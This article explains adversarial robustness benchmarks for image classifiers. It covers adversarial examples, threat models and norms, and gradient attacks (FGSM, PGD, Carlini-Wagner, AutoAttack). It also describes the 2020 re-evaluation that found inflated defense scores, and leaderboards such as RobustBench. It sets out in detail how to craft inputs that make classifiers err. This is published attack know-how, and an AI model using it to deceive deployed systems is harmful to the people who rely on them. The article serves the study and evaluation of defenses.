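# Adversarial robustness benchmarks for image classifiers and their use in directing safety research

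## Adversarial examples and what a robustness benchmark specifies

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "tabby cat", to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong while the correct label stays the same. In the best-known cases, the alteration is too small for a person to see. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph that a leading model of its day labelled "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After a change the audience couldn't see, the model labelled it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. An adversarial robustness benchmark measures how often a classifier stays correct when someone alters its inputs in this way, under the same rules for every model.

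### Pictures, gradients and the discovery

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers, using a large set of adjustable weights, to produce one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. To train it, developers run labelled pictures through the network and compute the loss, a number that is high when the scores favour a wrong class. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. They move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat the process many thousands of times.

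An attacker can apply the same calculation to the image by holding the weights fixed and taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The gradient shows which way to change each value to increase the loss. As Carlini said in the talk, anyone who can train a model this way can also attack it.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported adversarial examples in image networks and coined the term. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They made AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, label photographs of quite different things "ostrich" after changes that a viewer could hardly see. Other networks, with different designs or different training data, often misclassified the same altered images, so a quirk of one training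 run could not easily explain the errors.

### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples largely to the linear behavior of deep networks, whereas early guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A simple linear classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change every value by at most ε, the most effective attack changes each one by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every change shifts the total the same way. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

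For a small picture with 3,072 values and an ε of 8/255 of the full range, the attacker shifts the score by about 96m. Pushing each value up or down by ε at random typically shifts it by about εm√n, or 1.7m if the weights are all of similar size, because most of the pushes cancel. The random shift is about 55 times smaller even though each value changes by the same amount.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this idea to build a one-step attack. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, a strong network at the time, gave an ImageNet photograph by moving each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, larger changes raised a network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers.

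Their explanation is still disputed. Many modern networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from a picture to its adversarial version and found that the two lie in different regions, with more nonlinearity along that path than along a random one. This is strong evidence against the literal claim that the network is linear between the two pictures, but weaker evidence against the argument that many small changes add up to a large one. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found that the distances from ordinary pictures to real networks' nearest errors were close to what a linear model would give.

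### The dataset and the threat model

To measure robustness to adversarial examples in a way that different laboratories can compare, a benchmark has to fix the dataset, the threat model (what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows), the attack and the scoring method.

Most of the work uses a few public datasets. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, with 1,000 images from each class set aside for testing. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 and also CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. CIFAR-10 has long been used to test classifiers, but according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, it dates from 2009 and was originally meant for evaluating generative models. ImageNet is larger, with more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks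 for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describes the yearly contest, begun in 2010, that made ImageNet a standard test. According to *Exploring the Vision Processing Unit as Co-processor for Inference* (2018), researchers commonly test on the validation set of the 2012 contest, which has 50,000 images.

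Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They insist that researchers state a threat model even if they have no interest in security, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could trivially refute the claim by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

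A benchmark usually limits the attacker's capabilities with a norm, a measure of the size of the change δ that the attacker adds to the image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm allowed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard, sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

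A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32×3 = 3,072 values, and a limit of 8/255 lets each one change by about 3% of its range. Each value can then take up to 17 settings (eight steps up, eight down, or no change), which allows up to about 10^3,780 different images around a single test image. An ImageNet input is usually 224×224×3, or 150,528 values, and a limit of 4/255 lets each one change by about 1.6%. The ImageNet limit is half as large per value, but it applies to 49 times as many values. In the linear classifier above, with weights of the same average size, the greatest shift would rise from 96m to about 2,361m.

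The ℓ2 budget allows a different set of images. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker on CIFAR-10 can change one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ rule forbids, or change all 3,072 values by a little over two steps out of 255. Changing every value by the full 8/255 that the ℓ∞ rule allows gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget. A model can therefore do well under one norm and badly under the other, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing the norm. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack as a break if it succeeds only outside the limits claimed for a defense (a model or method meant to keep predictions correct under attack).

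Croce and colleagues took their perturbation budgets from earlier literature, using thresholds chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every picture within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a stricter argument, that a classifier should not react to a change too small for the camera or the file format to record. That argument cannot justify the 8/255 budget in use, which is eight times the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

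An attack may be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, meaning that the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Any attack that achieves a targeted goal also achieves the untargeted one, so the untargeted goal is easier for the attacker and harder for the model to withstand. Robust accuracy on the standard benchmarks counts any wrong label as a failure.

The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has everything, including the weights, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may have only a limited number of queries to the model, or only a similar model on which to prepare the pictures. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with the same seven-step method but three sources of gradients.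 The network's accuracy was 87.3% with no attack. It fell to 50.0% when the gradients came from the network itself, to 64.2% when they came from a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images.

The standard benchmarks assume the white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The assumption is also practical, because a model that truly withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box attacks under the same budget. A model that withstands only black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

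### The score, and why an attack can only bound it

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model f classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no permitted change alters the correct prediction:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\, f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \,\}$$

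Here N is the number of test images, x_i is an image, y_i is its correct label, and **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it fails. The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

The words "for every" make robust accuracy hard to compute exactly. Nobody can try 10^3,780 pictures, and no general shortcut exists. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard (in effect, hopeless at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack, a procedure that searches for one bad δ. If it finds one, that image is certainly not robust. If it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have missed one. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

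The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the perturbation budget held fixed, it scored 56.1% under a one-step white-box attack, 50.0% under seven steps, and 45.8% under twenty. Had they stopped at the one-step attack, they would have reported a figure at least ten points too high. Even 45.8% is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might lower it further. A benchmark therefore has to fix the attack as well as the dataset and the threat model. A mathematical certificate gives a lower bound instead, though Croce and colleagues report that it is often very loose.

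### Worst case and random noise

Accuracy under random noise is much easier to measure than adversarial robustness, but it is a different quantity. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

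Ford and colleagues explain how a model can classify most noisy copies of a picture correctly and still have an error close to the original. For a linear classifier, the distance from a picture to its nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is at distance 5.54, because many small random changes add up to a large one. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy is, even though the model is right on 99% of those copies. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion would move the nearest error only to 0.60, still about nine times closer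 than a typical noisy copy.

The gap between a classifier's tolerance of random noise and its tolerance of worst-case changes grows with image size. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, showed that classifiers tolerate random noise better by a factor on the order of the square root of the number of input values, and they confirmed this prediction on a deep ImageNet network. Training on random noise does not close the gap. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about the same as a network with no such training, whereas training on adversarial examples cut the error to 17.9% (against their own one-step attack, which is weak by later standards).

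Random testing also misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, which a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching. An adversary searches for failures deliberately, so if a capable adversary tries hard and cannot make the system fail, there is good reason to think it will not fail by chance either.

That reasoning links cats and guacamole to AI safety, where the concern is often rare, serious failures that ordinary testing misses. Few safety problems have a measure as exact as robust accuracy. The correct answer is known in advance, the budget is a number, and anyone can check a successful attack by running the model on the altered picture. Yet Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Stanislav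 Fort, a machine-learning researcher, has called for a concerted effort on the problem, while Carlini, in the talk to alignment researchers, presented the field's history as a warning. How has such a precise measure affected the research built around it, and should safety researchers organize their work around it too?

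## How white-box attacks find adversarial images

A white-box attacker can compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, and most of the attacks behind published robustness scores use this gradient to determine how to alter an image. They differ in how many steps they take, which loss they are designed to raise, and whether the perturbation budget is fixed. Poor choices of these settings have inflated some reported scores by more than 30 percentage points.

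### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For example, the linear classifier from the previous section answers "cat" when its score, w·x, is above zero. The best ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel value by the full ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear classifier's weights are all 0.01 in size, ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, and the best attack with ε = 8/255 lowers the score by about 0.96. A "cat" score of 0.5 would fall to −0.46. Random changes of the same size typically shift the score by only about 0.017, so the classification almost certainly stays the same. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best attack changes each value in proportion to its weight and lowers the score by about 0.28.

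A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x with label y its loss L behaves roughly as if it were, with the gradient in the place of the weights:

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,\,y) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x,\,y)$$

The one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the linear recipe to this approximation:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,\,y))$$

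FGSM needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, no ℓ∞ attack can do better. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

For a deep network, the gradient at the original image may no longer point in a direction that increases the loss once every pixel has moved by ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found extra nonlinearity in the FGSM direction, which suggests that this is a real problem. Developers can also train a network that resists FGSM but few other attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to multi-step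 attacks.

Mądry and colleagues also show that FGSM can greatly overestimate a classifier's robustness. They cite the 70% accuracy that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported in 2015 under FGSM at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. No classifier can do better than guess on those squares, so the 70% accuracy reflected a weak attack.

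### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name comes from methods that minimize a function; here the attacker climbs the loss instead.) For the ℓ∞ budget, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,\,y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest point that the budget allows. Under ℓ∞ the projection just clips each value. If a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale and the budget is 8, the value must stay between 92 and 108, and a step that would take it to 110 leaves it at 108. Under ℓ2, the projection shortens the whole change δ to length ε whenever it has grown too long. The attack also keeps every value within the range of a valid image.

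On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 with a budget of 8. Seven such steps can move a pixel value by up to 14, which is enough to cross most of the 16-unit range the budget allows and to reverse direction if the gradient changes sign.

PGD can still get stuck at a local maximum, an altered image whose loss is higher than that of its close neighbours but not the highest within the budget. Attackers therefore start from a random point within the budget. They often repeat the attack from several random points and count it as successful if any run succeeds. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, one of Mądry and colleagues' networks scored 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from a single start. Increasing the steps to 100 lowered the PGD score to 91.8%, increasing the starts to 20 lowered it to 90.4%, and doing both lowered it to 89.3%.

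Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images to see what additional restarts might find. The runs ended at many different altered images with very similar final losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find images with much higher loss than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated images with much higher loss could exist that none of their runs had reached. The experiments also measured cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which later turned out to be a poor guide for attacking some models.

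### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD take the budget as given and look for an error inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead look for the smallest change that produces an error. Their attack minimizes a sum of two terms:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

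The first term is the squared size of the change, and the second is a margin loss. Z_i is the network's raw score, or logit, for class i, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants the network to predict. With κ = 0, f is positive as long as some other class scores higher than t, and it reaches zero when t's score matches the highest of the others. With a larger κ, the attack continues until t's score is at least κ above every other score, so the network makes the error with more confidence.

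The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the altered image stays close to the original but keeps its class, and if c is too large, the attack changes the image more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works. They tested 20 values of c per attack, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping, they write the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and let the attack adjust v, which can take any value. They then round the result to whole pixel values and check that the attack still succeeds, because rounding can undo very small changes. In one extreme case on ImageNet, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value was enough for the attack to succeed.

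Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST cases. With randomly chosen target classes and the tanh method, cross-entropy always found an adversarial example, but its changes were about 25% larger on average than those from the margin loss on logits (4.35 against 3.47). Three candidates that used the network's final probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. The gradient of such losses is tiny when the network's confidence is high and grows so much as the image approaches an error that no single value of c can balance the loss against distance. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly a 500,000-fold increase.

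The attack became well known because it succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defense that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%. It is not stronger than PGD in every setting, though. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the margin loss for 30 steps on their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 46.8%, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy loss.

### AutoAttack: four attacks with fixed settings

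All of these attacks have settings, and in a paper that proposes a defense, the people who choose them usually hope the attack will fail. A badly chosen step size makes a defense look better than it is, even if nobody intends it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines for testing defenses could still test them incorrectly. They built AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model and dataset.

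Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at 2ε, so the first ℓ∞ step can move a pixel value from one edge of its allowed range to the other. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. This schedule lets the attack search widely at first and then more and more closely around its best result. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

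Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with robust accuracy averaging 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the strongest single version of PGD. Switching to the new loss that Croce and Hein proposed made a bigger difference, lowering the APGD average to 48.53%.

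To see why, start with how a network turns logits into probabilities. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where z_i are the logits, p_i the probabilities and y the correct class. If p_y is almost 1, every other p_i is almost 0, and the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct. The correct class then has a probability of about 87%, and the gradient is usable. Now multiply every logit by 100. The classifier gives the same answer on every image, so it is exactly as robust as before, but the other two probabilities are now so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient becomes exactly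 zero, and PGD has nothing to follow.

Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

where z_r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and s_1 and s_3 are the highest and third-highest logits overall. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For logits of 500, 300 and 100, it is −200/400, which is also −0.5, because the scale cancels. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing either. The Carlini-Wagner margin would go from −2 to −200, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still cause trouble for it. In tests on the same models, the margin loss sometimes left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR loss did, and it was never better by more than 5 points.

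A CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. Croce and Hein found that the cross-entropy gradient on this model was zero for almost every pixel value, and that dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

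AutoAttack uses the targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

$$\text{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

Here s_4 is the fourth-highest logit. The denominator has to change because, if t were the third-ranked class of a correctly classified image, the old denominator would equal the numerator with its sign reversed, and the loss would be stuck at −1. The attack targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn (all of them on CIFAR-10), though any wrong label still counts as a success. This makes the search more thorough. On a model by Kim and Wang, the untargeted version left 48.41% of images correctly classified, and the targeted version left 35.93%.

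The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image, and uses this approximation to choose where to move next. It uses gradients of the logits rather than of the loss, so a saturated softmax does not stop it.

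The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes a random change to the image, queries the model for new scores, and keeps the change if the scores have moved closer to a misclassification. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, but it can succeed where misleading gradients cause the other attacks to fail.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, since one success is enough to settle the matter. The ensemble's score can therefore be lower than the score under any one attack. In this made-up example, the model classifies all five unaltered images correctly:

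| Image | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct | no |
| 2 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | no |
| 3 | correct | correct | wrong | correct | no |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% | **20%** |

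In practice, the gap between the strongest single attack and the ensemble is much smaller. A model by Xiao and colleagues scored 20.44% under Square Attack, its lowest score under any single attack, and 18.50% under the ensemble. For the first 15 models that Croce and Hein list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ensemble lowered the score by at most 0.3 points compared with the targeted DLR attack alone. Running several attacks matters more as a safeguard, because most of them can fail badly on some model. One model kept 89% accuracy under cross-entropy APGD but fell to zero under the targeted DLR attack. FAB found no adversarial examples for the model by Xiao and colleagues.

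### What the 2020 re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences, without adapting the attacks to any defense. Of 49 deterministic models, all but one had lower accuracy under attack than their papers had reported. Thirteen fell by more than 10 points, and eight of those fell by more than 30. The worst case was an MNIST model that went from a reported 64.25% to zero. The exception scored 52.84% against a reported 52.81%, which came from an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

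Croce and Hein also obtained nine results for randomized models, whose output for the same image can vary. For these they averaged the gradient over 20 computations before each step and left out FAB. All nine scores were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same averaging over 20 samples in its main test.

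Most of the other drops were between 1 and 6 points, as one would expect if the original evaluations had run a reasonable attack for slightly too short a time. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD holds up fairly well in this group. A CIFAR-10 model from their work scored 44.04% under AutoAttack, 3 points below the reported figure. The large drops mattered more because they changed which ideas seemed to work. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, a model by Zhang and Xu had the highest reported score, 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, well below the much older model from Mądry and colleagues. Nearly all the models that kept their high rankings used some form of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated against the model as it learns).

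Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. Its scores are still upper bounds, since a defense can resist all four attacks without being robust. But because anyone can run the same test without choosing settings, it removed the most common source of inflated scores.

### Measuring robustness across perturbation sizes

AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) argues that a single number is not enough. It measures robust accuracy as a curve that starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε grows. Minimum-norm attacks produce this curve by searching for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel each image. If the smallest change found for an image has size d, the image counts as robust for every ε below d, so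 one set of runs gives the whole curve.

Scionis and colleagues object to testing at one ε mainly because the curves of two models can cross. On ImageNet, one model scores 53.9% and another 45.2% under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but the second model scores higher at a larger budget. When they varied ε and ranked the models again by AutoAttack score, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. Some of this movement is unsurprising, because the ranking at very small budgets is close to a ranking by clean accuracy, and the most accurate models are often not the most robust. For ℓ∞, they report only one pair of models that changes order beyond the usual budget.

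They also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how much a stronger attack might find, and that users cannot adjust how much computation it uses. To address this, they ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that lowers its limit on the size of the change after each success and raises it after a failure. For each image, they kept the smallest change that any attack had found. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. A greedy procedure then built ensembles that needed fewer queries (forward or backward passes through the model). At each step, it allocated queries to the attack that brought the result closest to the frontier relative to the number of queries used. They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

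| Norm | Held-out models on which the 12,000-query ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack at the usual ε | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so AutoAttack remains slightly ahead for ℓ∞ at the usual budget. The new ensembles' advantage under ℓ2 comes mostly from models trained against a different norm. Their biggest gain was on an ImageNet model trained for ℓ∞ robustness, whose robust accuracy under ℓ2 fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 changes, the two methods' results differ by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack was close to the frontier for ℓ∞. On every model, it removed at least 98% as much area from under the curve as the whole pool did.

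The new method is more useful for comparing models. More queries can reveal smaller harmful changes, so they can lower a model's curve but never raise it. If a new defense has a lower curve after 4,000 queries than an established one has after 12,000, the researcher can reject the new defense without running the remaining queries. For a full ranking, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area under a best-case curve, which uses the most robust model for each image. This avoids choosing one ε, but it gives weight to changes well above the usual sizes, and the larger the change, the less safe it is to assume that the correct label stays the same.

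The pool also contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool cannot fairly test a defense that hides or distorts its gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this kind of case.

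## The standard benchmarks and their rules

Robustness scores depend on who runs the attack and how, so a benchmark needs rules about what researchers submit, which attacks the organizers run, and which score they publish. RobustBench has provided the usual rules for image classifiers since 2020. Much of its design responds to weaknesses in several earlier contests and lists that used different rules.

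### Contests and lists before RobustBench

In *mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack a single network, which they had trained to recognize handwritten digits despite changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. Entrants submitted an altered copy of the whole MNIST test set, which has 10,000 images of 784 pixel values each. The organizers checked that every change was within the limit and reported the network's accuracy on the altered images. At first they kept the network's weights secret, so entrants had to prepare their images on other models. They published a hash of the weight file, so that when they released the file in October 2017, anyone could confirm it was the same network entrants had been attacking.

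The best entry against the secret weights lowered the network's accuracy to 92.76%. Once the weights were public, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts lowered it to 89.62%, and nearly four years of further entries only lowered it to 88.00%. The group stopped taking entries in May 2022. *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the same format on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and keeping the weights secret made more difference there. The best entry without the weights lowered accuracy to 63.39%, while 20-step PGD with the weights lowered it to 47.04%. A stronger attack reached 44.71% in August 2018.

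Each of the two challenges tested one network thoroughly but could not compare defenses. Researchers also kept refining their attacks on the same few models. Croce and colleagues note that the two best attacks on the CIFAR-10 network eventually differed by only 0.03 points, and they suspect that some attacks had overfitted to widely used defenses.

In Google Brain's competition at the NIPS 2017 conference, teams submitted attacks and defenses as programs, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense. A defense earned points for each altered picture it classified correctly, totaled over all the attacks, so it could place well even if it did badly against one attack. In the made-up table in the previous section, the model's accuracy averages 70% over the four attacks but is only 20% against an attacker who can use whichever attack works on each picture. Carlini later criticized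 another benchmark, DEEPSEC, for the same kind of averaging.

The successor contest, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), had stricter rules for models. It required every classifier to be deterministic and to process one image at a time without remembering earlier ones, and it allowed attacks up to 1,000 queries per image. Croce and colleagues point out that both NIPS contests had a deadline and so could only identify the best defenses at the time.

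The website robust-ml lists published defenses with their code, their threat models and the accuracy that their inventors claim. Its maintainers invite other people to submit analyses, with no deadline, but ran no attacks themselves. The claims are hard to compare. The claimed accuracy for one CIFAR-10 entry is 46% at 8/255, measured on all test images. For one ImageNet entry it is 86% at 10/255, but only on images that the underlying model had already classified correctly. A third entry gives no accuracy under attack, only a 0.45% success rate for an attacker who may change up to 112 pixels. According to Croce and colleagues, outsiders submitted analyses too rarely for the list to remain a useful overview of the field.

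For *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Dong's team ran the attacks itself and published the code as a library called ARES. The paper plots accuracy under each attack against the perturbation budget ε. The team found these curves by a binary search on ε, with 20 attack steps per trial for white-box attacks and 10 for attacks prepared on another model. Croce and colleagues object that the CIFAR-10 comparison covered only three defenses for ℓ∞ and two for ℓ2, left out some of the best attacks and defenses, and in a few cases reported higher robustness than the original papers had. Organizers of a later contest used ARES to run participants' white-box attacks on 15 defenses at a time, and a 2023 successor, ARES-Bench, includes robustness curves for 55 ImageNet models.

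### What RobustBench takes in and reports

RobustBench combines an open-ended list with a test that its maintainers run. It has separate leaderboards, or tracks, for different datasets and kinds of change to the images. The table gives the number of models that Croce and colleagues listed in RobustBench's public library, the Model Zoo, in May 2026. It leaves out ordinary networks included for comparison.

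| Dataset | Allowed change | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | common corruptions | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | common corruptions | 12 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 29 |
| ImageNet | common corruptions | 10 |

The ℓ∞ tracks get most of the attention. RobustBench also has an ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-100, but its library contains no models for it.

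To enter a model, researchers need a public paper that describes the method, and they must give the maintainers the trained weights, which can stay private. The maintainers then run AutoAttack independently. They may temporarily list a model based on its developers' own AutoAttack run, but they mark the result as unverified and can remove it if they never receive the weights.

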